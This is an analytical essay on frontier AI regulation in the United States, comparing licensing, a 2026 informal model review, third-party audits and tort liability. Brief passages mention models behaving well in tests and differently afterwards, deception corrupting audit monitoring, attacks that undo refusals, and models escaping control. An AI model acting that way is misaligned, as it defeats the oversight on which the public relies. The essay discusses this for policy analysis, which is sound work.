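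Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, makes the competition argument from experience. The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he recalls that broadcast licences were meant to promote competition and a diversity of voices, but that the industry gradually got those conditions weakened or removed. What remained mostly protected the licence holders. Licensing also didn't stop unlicensed broadcasters. The FCC shut down one pirate station that consisted of a laptop and an ordinary transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and Wheeler expects free open models to make "pirate AI" just as easy.

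The comparison with radio is weaker on competition than on piracy. A broadcast licence has to exclude others because two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, whereas any number of companies could get an AI licence by meeting the same safety standard. Wheeler himself notes that AI models aren't scarce in the way that airwaves are. The cost of meeting the standard could still favour big companies, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for small ones.

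Wheeler is also closer to the supporters than his title implies. He wants a new federal agency with the power to enforce standards on everyone who offers AI, and not just on the largest developers. His model is the FCC's rule for electronic devices, under which even a talking Elmo doll had to meet limits on radio interference and carried a certification seal. A rule that a product must meet a published standard isn't far from a licence for that product. What he rejects is a special permit for a few companies. (Brookings discloses that Google, Meta and Microsoft are among its donors. Since Microsoft had publicly backed licensing, it is hard to say which way that interest would push him.)

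### Whether licensing models would prevent the harm

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, ask whether licensing models would target the right thing. Many licensing proposals followed reports that chatbots could help amateurs make biological weapons. One source of the alarm was a Massachusetts Institute of Technology exercise in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how to cause a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. If a model adds little to publicly available information, licensing it won't prevent many attacks, and the government might do better to control laboratories and raw materials.

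That was a reasonable doubt about the chatbots of 2023, but it is much weaker now. The federal review of AI models in 2026 came about because Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had breakthrough hacking abilities. The alternative that Guha and colleagues had in mind also isn't available for hacking, because a hacker doesn't need a laboratory or a supplier of pathogens. But their test is still a good one. Before licensing a model, a government should ask what the model adds to the danger and whether some other control would work better.

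Their objection to the standards themselves has held up better. Regulators test a car by imitating common crashes, because they know how people use cars. A general-purpose model has no particular task, and nobody knows all its uses when it is new. Supporters can reply that a regulator could work from a list of dangers, checking whether a model would help someone build a weapon, for example, without knowing its other uses. This reduces the problem, but the regulator would still miss any danger not on the list.

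Updates also complicate licensing. Developers change their models often, sometimes to fix a fault, and a change can alter the risks. Requiring approval for every update will slow repairs, but requiring it for none may leave the company running a model that the regulator has never seen.

The two sides are closer than they seem on whether the government could handle licensing. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford HAI, to which several of these scholars belong, warns that a single AI "super-regulator" could duplicate or contradict the work of existing agencies. It recommends incident reports and third-party audits under government oversight, which would let officials learn about risks without a drastic increase in staff. Anderljung and colleagues likewise say that a regulator without enough expertise is liable to capture, meaning that it ends up serving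 the industry it oversees. They suggest protections such as a waiting period before former officials can work for the companies they regulated. Neither group thought the government was ready for licensing at the time, but they disagree about whether it should prepare for it.

### What the FDA has that an AI regulator would lack

Carpenter and Ezell, both at Harvard, examine the FDA comparison most closely. They define approval regulation as a system in which the regulator makes a company test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step, such as selling it. President Biden's 2023 executive order didn't meet this definition, because it made developers report some test results but didn't let the government veto a release because of them.

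Testing and the FDA's veto reinforce each other. A drug company tests more thoroughly than it otherwise would because it has to satisfy a regulator whose standard is higher than its own. It also has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because drug companies make most of their profit from new products and it will soon need approval for another. This part of the FDA's system might suit AI well, since frontier developers also depend on regularly releasing new models.

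Other parts of drug approval don't carry over to AI as easily. A drug is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, so the FDA knows what it is approving. But people can modify an AI model after its release by training it further or building it into other software, and it isn't clear how much change makes it a new product. These changes also make evidence harder to accumulate. Doctors can pool reports from thousands of patients who took the same drug, but a report about one version of a model may not apply to the next.

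A drug that fails its trials is unlikely to hurt anyone if it is never sold, but an unreleased AI model can be dangerous if someone steals it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether large training runs should need approval too.

Drug trials can reveal most of the harms that matter. Regulators know that many drugs strain the liver, and they can measure the damage and estimate its probability. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000, which is good enough for many medicines. But suppose that people have a billion conversations with a model, and that one in every 100 million leads to a disaster. There would be about ten disasters, and testers would need around 300 million harmless conversations to rule out a rate that high with the same confidence. Those conversations would also have to resemble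 real use, including use by criminals, who don't behave like a random sample of users.

Carpenter and Ezell's deeper worry is that nobody can list the possible disasters. Developers commonly use red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, but testers mostly look for problems they have already imagined. Similarly, financial regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis that didn't include a large enough fall in house prices. Some researchers also suspect that advanced models, unlike drugs, could learn during training to behave well in tests and differently afterwards.

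The regulator also has to see what companies are doing. Even the FDA struggles with this after approval. One study of drugs approved in 2008 found that by 2013 companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run follow-up studies. American bank regulators do better, partly because government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners. An AI regulator might see only some tests, or study the original model but not the modified version that people use.

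Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval regulation may not exist yet, but they explicitly don't conclude that it is impossible. The FDA's powers took decades to develop. A 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them only once they were on the market. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies didn't have to prove that a drug worked until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell would start with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, and use what regulators learn to build standard tests. They also doubt that strict rules always drive companies to laxer countries, since Europe's drug rules were once weaker than America's but later became more like them.

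But they also admit that going step by step has a problem, because the worst AI risks may create conditions that are hard to escape. Crises helped push the FDA towards stricter rules, and a country can survive a bad drug and learn from it. After a big enough AI disaster, there may be no second attempt. Their paper therefore partly supports both sides. A company could fairly cite it to argue that current tests can't support a licensing decision, but would be misusing it to argue that the government should wait until something goes wrong.

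### The informal review of 2026

While scholars debated whether the government should license models, the Trump administration began doing something very similar without a licensing law. On 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's announcement about Mythos, the president signed an order that set up a voluntary review of the most capable models. The review would last 30 days and cover models that met certain classified benchmarks, which the public might never see, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. A draft had allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. The final text ruled out any reading that would create a mandatory licence. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the order.

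Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, is the main account of what followed. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public use. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to do so. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a full launch. In early August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework but declined to publish it.

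The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of President Trump, but people on the right describe the review in the same way. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The table compares the review with the licences proposed by Smith and by Anderljung and colleagues.

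| Step | Proposed licence | Review in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs permission | Frontier developers, and perhaps the data centres they use | Developers whose models reach a classified threshold |
| What they provide | Evidence of security, test results and plans for monitoring | Early access to the model |
| Who decides | An agency with legal authority to grant licences | The administration, under an unpublished framework |
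| How they lose permission | The agency revokes the licence if they break its conditions | No published grounds, though Commerce used export controls against Anthropic |

Supporters of licensing can take some encouragement from this. The government delayed a major release, OpenAI had its answer within two weeks of the limited launch, and the leading American developers complied. That counts against the strongest version of the claim that licensing can't be enforced, at least for a few well-known companies based in the United States. But it doesn't show whether licensing could be enforced against developers who want to avoid the rules. A commentary in Just Security criticises the order on this point, because a voluntary review can't bind a reckless lab, a lab that a foreign adversary controls, or one that changes its mind about cooperating.

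Opponents can point to how much discretion officials had. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) criticises the order for relying on broad executive power and bypassing ordinary rule-making. Conner notes that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when it restricted the company's models. He accepts that the restriction may have been legitimate. But without published rules, outsiders can't tell whether it was, and an administration could secretly give a favoured company or political party early access. The need for future approval, which makes drug companies behave well in front of the FDA, also gives AI companies a reason not to complain.

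The complaint, though, is mainly about secrecy and only partly about prior approval. A licensing law could require published standards, written reasons for decisions and a right of appeal, even if some of the tests stayed secret. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials could keep their red-teaming benchmarks classified but publish a simple screen, based on computing power or capabilities, so that developers at least know whether the review covers them. When Conner returned to the subject in October, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

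Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn about safety from the episode. Carpenter and Ezell hoped that early, lighter forms of regulation would show which tests work. Officials may have learned that in 2026, but scholars can't, because they don't know which tests were run, what the results were or whether the delay to GPT-5.6 prevented any harm. For the same reason, the episode is weak evidence for or against a proper licensing system.

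The events of June seem to have hardened opinions more than they changed them. The Foundation for American Innovation writer had predicted that the order would amount to licensing, and took those events as proof. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, published by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), Kristian Stout praised the order for not requiring a "federal permission slip" for every model, but warned that it could still turn into a gatekeeping system that favours established companies. Conner objects to the secret review but wants Congress to consider giving the president temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review. The clearest reversal came from the administration, which was soon clearing individual models for release after issuing an order that disclaimed any such power.

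The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would turn this practice into law. A statute with clear standards and appeals would meet much of Conner's objection, but one that simply told officials to approve safe models would leave them most of the discretion they have now. Neither would answer Carpenter and Ezell, who doubt whether the tests can support the decision. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Senator Adam Schiff, had earlier called for independent monitors inside AI companies. Such monitors could help a regulator judge an application, whoever gives permission.

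### Where independent experts divide

Someone can support one form of licensing and oppose another, so the benchmark argument needs more specific questions. One is whether a developer should need permission to train a model or only to release it. Marcus's proposal was about large-scale deployment, and MONITOR also applies at release. Smith would set requirements from the data centre onwards, because a thief can take a model before anyone releases it. Anderljung and colleagues add that a company might use its most dangerous model internally and never release it. They point out that American law already controls some risky research. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate, and people who handle certain dangerous pathogens have to register and accept inspections. The case against licensing at the training stage is that there is nothing yet to test, so the regulator would be stopping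 research based on a guess about the result.

So the question is partly whether to license the model or the company. Before training, the regulator can judge only the company. The FDA's system focuses more on the molecule than the firm, and most AI proposals also focus on the model. But Guha and colleagues describe a 2023 bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham that would license dominant technology platforms as companies and require their executives to certify compliance each year. A company licence works better with frequent updates because the developer wouldn't need new permission for each one. But it is closer to the broadcast licences that Wheeler saw become protection for their holders, and a well-run company can still produce a dangerous model.

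An approval rule like MONITOR's puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a model stays unreleased if officials can't decide. If officials have only a power to block, the release goes ahead when they can't decide. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that took the second approach. Anthropic's leaked draft put even more of the burden on the government, which would also have had to persuade a court.

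The burden of proof matters so much because the evidence will often be inconclusive. Suppose that delaying a safe model costs $1 billion and releasing a dangerous one costs $1 trillion. On average, it is better to hold a model back if there is more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet put reliable numbers on such risks. If they are right, regulators often won't know whether a model's risk is above or below that level, and whoever has to prove their case will usually lose. Smith would put the burden on developers, whereas Conner's safeguards would require the government to justify a restriction. People who agree about the tests can still disagree about who should bear the burden, because they differ on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

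Some independent experts agree with companies that object to having to prove a model safe before release. Their views give less support to a company that also opposes the alternatives, because none of them recommends doing nothing in place of licensing. Wheeler wants enforceable standards for all AI developers, the Stanford group wants incident reports and audits, and Carpenter and Ezell want regulators to start learning now.

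## Third-party audits: whether to require them and who should control them

Several critics of licensing recommend outside audits instead, and nearly all the experts in the surveys supported auditing powerful models. Many politicians and companies now say they agree. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers proposals from state legislatures, Congress, the executive branch and the industry. But "audit" could mean three weeks of testing one chatbot or a permanent team of inspectors with access to everything a company does. Supporters of outside audits also disagree about what to check, who should pay, and what should happen when an auditor finds something wrong.

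### What an audit can cover

An auditor can examine a model, the company that built it, or the company's promises. Auditing a model means testing what it can do, such as whether it will write working attack code, and how easily users can get around its refusals. Auditing a company means looking at who decides on releases, how well the company protects its models from theft and how it responds to incidents. Auditing promises means checking whether the company keeps the commitments in its safety policy.

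Most outside assessments so far have covered models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that such an assessment can describe the model accurately and still misjudge the danger. (AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, led the paper, with contributors from more than twenty other organisations.) The company may have a riskier experimental model that only its staff use, or it may give the audited model a new tool a week later. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when other software chains many of its actions together. Good safeguards on a public product don't help much if a thief can copy the model's weights from a badly protected data centre.

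A company's promises are probably the easiest thing to audit, but this kind of audit only checks whether the company kept them. Brundage and colleagues note that companies often describe their safeguards vaguely and set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk. Existing laws mostly require a company to have a safety policy but set few requirements for how strict it must be. Such an audit could therefore expose dishonesty or carelessness but not an inadequate policy, and a company with a lax policy could pass by following it faithfully.

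### What the auditor needs to see

How much an audit reveals also depends on the auditor's access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds. With black-box access, an auditor can only send queries and read the answers, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gave to different words. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the whole model, including its weights, and train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers related material, such as training data, source code, documentation and the company's own test results.

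When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside audits of the leading private models had mostly used black-box access, which lets auditors query a model but not see inside it. Their main objection is that no finite number of queries can show that a model will never misbehave. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With queries alone, she can look for pandering only in the conversations she collects. With white-box access, she can also check whether the model's internal activity differs between users who reveal conservative views and those who reveal liberal ones. If nothing in that activity distinguishes the two groups, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to their politics, even in conversations she never tried.

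White-box access also makes stronger attacks possible. Researchers used an open model, whose inner workings they could see, to develop some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Auditors who can train a model further can also check whether it has lost a dangerous ability or has only been trained to refuse, because a few harmful examples can undo the refusals. Outside-the-box access helps auditors decide where to look. For example, if they know what the company has already tested, they can concentrate on what it hasn't.

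*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access, but only as the minimum for a useful audit. Queries test how a system behaves in practice, work on any model whatever its design, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. This is compatible with the view of Casper and colleagues, who acknowledge that methods for interpreting a model's internals are still imperfect. A company could cite the 2024 paper on the risks of deeper access, but not to show that queries are always enough. Google came close to claiming this in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as checking inputs and outputs.

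Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and scope into four "AI Assurance Levels".

| Level | Time and access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, mostly querying one system | Anything the company deliberately hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months, with some internal access, company records and staff interviews | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
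| 3 | Several years, with full access to models and records | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous, with checks on the computing hardware | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought auditors could already work at level 1 and might reach level 2 by the middle of the year. They recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 4 was not yet feasible, but they thought it might be ready in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. So two experts who both support audits could mean arrangements that differ about tenfold in cost and even more in what they can detect.

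### The case for requiring audits

California's SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish information, and Brundage and colleagues argue that publication has limits. Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret, since a full description of a safeguard may help people defeat it. Outsiders would also need expert help to interpret much of the rest. The company has the details and the experts, but its managers may press the safety team to test less or approve a model early to meet a release date. Outside testers at government institutes in Britain and the United States have already found safety issues in models before release, which the developers then fixed.

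This shows that audits are useful, but companies could commission them voluntarily. The case for requiring them is that some companies wouldn't, and would gain an advantage over careful rivals that pay for an audit and wait for the result. Customers might insist on audits, but that puts little pressure on a developer with few customers. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence Inc., which doesn't prioritise releasing products.

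The audit fee itself is a weak objection for the largest companies. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million audit would cost such a company less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. Staff time and delayed releases could cost much more. A small start-up might find even a level 1 audit too expensive, which is a reason to exempt small companies.

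The campaign groups that wrote to the Senate in September 2026 relied more on recent events, citing whistleblowers' accounts and a summer of incidents involving groups of AI agents. They also accused the companies of not being fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Because companies decide what their voluntary commitments cover, the groups wanted audits to be mandatory and independent, with evaluators examining models before companies used them internally. Audits required only at public release would come too late to prevent incidents during earlier internal use. The groups didn't specify who should choose or pay the auditors.

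Brundage and colleagues are more cautious. They want auditing to become universal, but what they formally recommend is that governments require audits when they buy AI services, especially for health and defence. They describe a general mandate as a hedge against weak market pressure, warn that it could burden innovators without a matching gain in safety, and don't recommend a specific route to one. So their paper supports audits more strongly than it supports an immediate audit law. (Contributors didn't have to endorse every claim, and some work for organisations that would gain business from a mandate.)

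### The case for waiting

One reason to wait before requiring audits is the lack of agreement on what a good audit would test. Guha and colleagues found no technical consensus on standards for trustworthy AI and no clear path to one. They add that goals which sound compatible can conflict once they are written as rules. For instance, protecting privacy can make it harder to reduce discrimination. Brundage and colleagues also say that frontier audits have no universally accepted, detailed criteria. If the law requires audits too early, auditors may check whatever is easiest, and companies may work on passing those checks instead of on safety.

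Qualified auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* concludes that California will need to strengthen its assessment ecosystem. If a law required more audits than these people could do, less competent firms would probably do the rest. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI avoids this by requiring outside evaluation only to the extent that a company can find qualified evaluators. But that exception gives companies that don't want outside evaluation a reason to prefer that evaluators remain scarce.

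A weak audit could make people less safe by reassuring them. Financial auditors have long struggled with an "expectations gap", in which the public thinks an audit rules out fraud while the auditors promise much less. A level 1 audit of an AI system takes most of the company's statements on trust, yet customers and politicians may hear only that the model passed. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to state the level of assurance and what the audit excluded, and would have findings lapse when the system changes significantly. These rules would help careful readers but probably not people who see only a headline.

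The last worry is that an auditor with deep access could leak trade secrets or let someone steal a dangerous model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests remotely without copying the weights, or having them work in secure rooms at the company, much as international nuclear inspectors work on site. They also note that employees may be a greater danger to trade secrets than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. Remote access still needs work. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial involving Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute that covered only small systems not in commercial use. Secure rooms don't depend on new technology, so leaks are a better argument against remote white-box access than against deep audits in general.

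Waiting wouldn't solve all these problems. Secure software may improve without an audit law, but more people will probably train as auditors only if someone will hire them, and it is hard to write good standards without having done many audits. Brundage and colleagues thought auditors couldn't yet meet universal demand for the highest levels, but could probably provide broad coverage at the lower ones. The shortage therefore gives companies a much better reason to object to deep audits of every developer than to object to any mandate.

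### Who chooses and pays the auditor

AI evaluators now get most of their money from philanthropists and from the companies they assess. Anthropic's leaked draft forbids payment that depends on an audit's result. Brundage and colleagues agree with this rule but think it isn't enough, because an auditor who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to please the client.

Other industries also limit how much of an audit firm's income can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. This would be hard to copy in AI. If there are about five frontier companies and an auditor earns all its income from them in equal shares, each provides about 20%. The auditor could meet the limit only by finding a lot of other work.

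One of the few experiments on auditors' incentives took place among factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had had to submit a yearly audit from a firm that they chose and paid. The regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. Despite these safeguards, plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, too little to pay for the measurements it was supposed to contain.

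Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants and randomly selected about half for new rules that lasted two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000.
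- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Under the old rules, 29% of the readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, and many of these were just below it. The new rules cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't simply come from using more honest firms. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

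The trial doesn't show how much of this came from changing who paid, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package. They think the parts depended on each other. Repeat readings won't achieve much if a reputation for leniency still wins business, and random assignment won't achieve much if the fee is too low to cover the work. (They do have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year.)

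Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, and AI audits differ from the pollution audits they studied. The concentration of sulphur dioxide in a chimney has a correct value, which a second team can measure a week or two later. But two teams could both work honestly and still disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Paying AI auditors to match the second team might just teach them to guess its conclusion. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, whereas frontier AI has a handful, each with its own speciality.

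AI evaluators also depend on companies for access to their models. An evaluator funded by a charity may still soften its report so that the company lets it test the next model. A central fund like Gujarat's wouldn't remove that pressure unless the law also gave auditors a right of access to the models.

The failure of the old system is more relevant to AI than the size of the improvement. Gujarat already certified its auditors, made them rotate and threatened to disqualify dishonest ones. Those protections, which resemble ones people now propose for AI, didn't produce honest reports as long as plants could choose their own auditors and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work.

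Brundage and colleagues discuss other ways to pay for audits, including insurers, a fund run by the regulator, a levy on the industry and contributions from business customers. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on which works best, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. At level 3 and above, they would not let the audited company pay. A company that wants to keep paying its own auditor can fairly say that experts haven't agreed on a replacement, but it would be misleading to say that they are content with the present arrangement.

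### Accreditation and government testing

Brundage and colleagues want a programme to accredit auditors, and an oversight body to inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. The main danger is that strict entry requirements would shrink an already tiny profession, so Brundage and colleagues would let unaccredited specialists do narrower technical jobs on an audit. Doubts about how to accredit auditors are a reason to design the requirements carefully, but they give little support to letting evaluators certify themselves, as Anthropic's draft would.

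Accreditation also can't help an auditor examine decisions that nobody recorded. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but says it lacks truly independent verification and records made as events happen. Without them, he argues, oversight begins too late.

Brundage and colleagues prefer mostly private auditors under public supervision to testing by the government itself. They doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they don't want one institution to have too much power over AI. The Trump administration's handling of its informal review of new models in 2026 gives that last concern some weight. But government testers wouldn't depend on the companies for money, and they could use classified information about weapons. Brundage and colleagues think level 4 audits would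 probably need government involvement, partly for access to national security information.

Guha and colleagues judged that no federal agency was well placed to audit AI, and that ensuring private auditors are independent and accurate is notoriously difficult. The British government has since shown that a public body can recruit for this work. Its AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, making it larger than METR and Apollo Research combined. The American equivalent has much less money, so lack of capacity is still a fair objection to relying on government testers in the United States. A bigger budget could address that objection, but not concerns about political misuse.

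### What should follow from a bad finding

Brundage and colleagues expect auditors and companies to cooperate. The company could correct factual errors and fix problems before publication. Its board would get the full report, as would regulators in some cases, and the public would get a summary. This could work well when the company accepts the findings, but if it doesn't, the audit may change nothing unless someone else has the power to act.

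The plants in Gujarat had good reason to take an honest report seriously, because the regulator could fine them, close them or have their electricity cut off. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far over the pollution limit, which probably explains why the dirtiest plants improved most. An AI law could similarly let a regulator block a release or order fixes if an audit found problems.

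But the more an unfavorable report harms a company, the more the company gains from finding a lenient auditor. An auditor may also hesitate to write a report that could reduce a client's value by billions and lead to a lawsuit. (Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice.) So a law that attaches severe consequences to audits needs stricter rules on independence than one that only requires a published summary.

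### Three versions in Washington

Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors drew it from the broader Great American AI Act. Ripon Advance describes duties that vary with the developer's size and include independent audits, a risk-management framework and ongoing assessments. The table compares the bill, which its sponsors have since revised, with the SAFE AI Act and the White House Accord.

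| Measure | Who examines the developer | Is it compulsory? | Safety standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Yes, if it becomes law | No binding federal standards |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Yes, if it becomes law | Set by the federal government |
| White House Accord | Independent auditors | No, companies volunteer | None that bind companies by law |

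FRONTIER combines private evaluators with a government power to block dangerous models, so it is the closest of the three to what Brundage and colleagues describe. But without federal safety standards, its auditors may have to judge a company mainly by the company's own framework. A company could then pass an audit by faithfully following a lax policy.

The SAFE AI Act avoids this, and it also stops companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. Evaluators who are at the company every day could notice changes that an annual audit would miss. But the government would have to find enough of them, and people who work alongside a company's staff for years may come to share their outlook. Rotating the evaluators would reduce that risk, but some of what they had learned about the company would be lost.

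Companies can act on the Accord without waiting for Congress. But like the informal review of 2026, it can't bind a company that stays out or stops cooperating.

### Letting private regulators compete

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would let private bodies write the standards as well as check whether developers meet them. Ball was at three policy organisations at the time and, according to *Trust but Verify*, now works at OpenAI. His proposal works like this:

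1. A legislature sets up a commission to license private regulators. Applicants must show that they are technically competent and independent of the industry.
2. A developer can choose to join one of these regulators, which publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer every year.
3. If the developer passes, nobody can sue it in tort for harm that other people cause by misusing its models. (Tort law is the part of civil law that lets injured people claim compensation.)
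4. The private regulator can withdraw this protection if the developer breaks the standards. The protection also doesn't apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. The commission regularly audits the private regulators, and can revoke the licence of one that was negligent, for example because it ignored violations.

Ball thinks a single government agency would adapt too slowly. Several competing regulators, he argues, could try different methods, such as using AI agents to monitor developers, and competition would discourage them from piling up costly rules. He took much of the idea from a 2023 paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which, as Ball points out, the scheme would cover.

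Outsiders could still sue if a model escaped from its developer during internal testing and harmed them. Ball also suggests a variation in which full legal protection covers only harm below some amount, such as $500 million in property damage. Without such a cap, full protection would cover even the most catastrophic attacks carried out with a certified developer's model.

The obvious objection is that developers would join whichever regulator was most lenient, and regulators would relax their standards to attract them. Charlie Bullock raised a similar concern about unlicensed auditors. Ball's regulators would need licences, but they would still compete for the companies they regulate.

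Ball's proposal gives companies a reason to avoid lax regulators, because all of a regulator's clients can lose their protection if it fails. Suppose companies A and B both join a lax regulator, and B's model then causes a major harm that proper oversight would have prevented. The commission can revoke the regulator's licence, and both A and B then lose their protection. Ball also suggests divestment requirements and limits on how many of a regulator's staff can come from the industry.

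Gujarat had a version of this safeguard. If the authorities found an auditor's report inaccurate, they could disqualify the auditor and void its reports for other plants. That threat didn't prevent widespread false reporting, probably because nobody routinely repeated the measurements. Ball's commission would audit the private regulators, which might make his threat more credible, but it would also have to re-examine some of the developers. Otherwise, it might not learn that a regulator was lax until after a disaster.

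If three of the five frontier developers used the same regulator, a commission might be very reluctant to revoke its licence, because doing so would strip most of the industry of liability protection at once. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct, so moderately lenient regulators could keep their licences. Brundage and colleagues, who include Ball, warn that granting a broad liability shield in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

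A company could cite Ball in support of private regulators only if it also accepted that the government should license and inspect those regulators. His scheme leaves out developers that would rather risk lawsuits, so how many join would depend largely on how much they fear being sued.

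## Liability: whether the threat of lawsuits can prevent catastrophe

People can already sue American developers for harm their models cause. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, writing in Lawfare, explain that a company owes a general duty of reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk. A developer that carelessly builds, stores or releases a model may therefore have to compensate people who never signed a contract with it. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer that Ramakrishnan wrote with two colleagues, covers large-scale harm caused by models themselves and by people using them. Scholars disagree about whether the threat of lawsuits, or a stronger version of it, could stop a company from taking a small risk of an enormous disaster.

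### Why paying for harm should make developers careful

When a developer sells access to a model, the price doesn't reflect the danger the model poses to third parties. Economists call that danger a negative externality, and the textbook remedy is to make whoever creates it pay for it.

Suppose a developer has to pay for all the harm its model does. Spending $10 million on safety would reduce the expected harm by $80 million, a second $10 million would reduce it by another $30 million, and a third by only $6 million. The developer will spend $20 million, because the third $10 million would cost more than it saves. That is also the best amount for society, and the developer arrives at it without any official needing to know what the money buys.

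Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks the main advantage of liability is that developers who expect to pay for accidents have a reason to look for new precautions, or to wait six months until better tools exist. Regulators can require precautions that experts already understand, but Weil told Filan (2024), in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that nobody yet knows which steps would make the most capable systems safe, and that most of the people likely to find out work at the labs.

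A tax could have the same effect in principle, and it suits problems like climate change better, because scientists can estimate how much a ton of carbon dioxide contributes but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability suits AI better, because the danger a training run adds is hard to estimate in advance, but investigators can often identify the system and its developer after an accident.

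The argument for liability works only if the developer expects to pay for all the damage it causes. A company can't pay more than it has, so the incentive liability creates is weakest for the largest disasters.

### Weil's proposal

Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person has to identify a reasonable precaution, other than not building the model, that would have prevented the injury. So if the whole industry's safety practices are inadequate, a developer that followed them may owe nothing. Weil would change the law in three ways.

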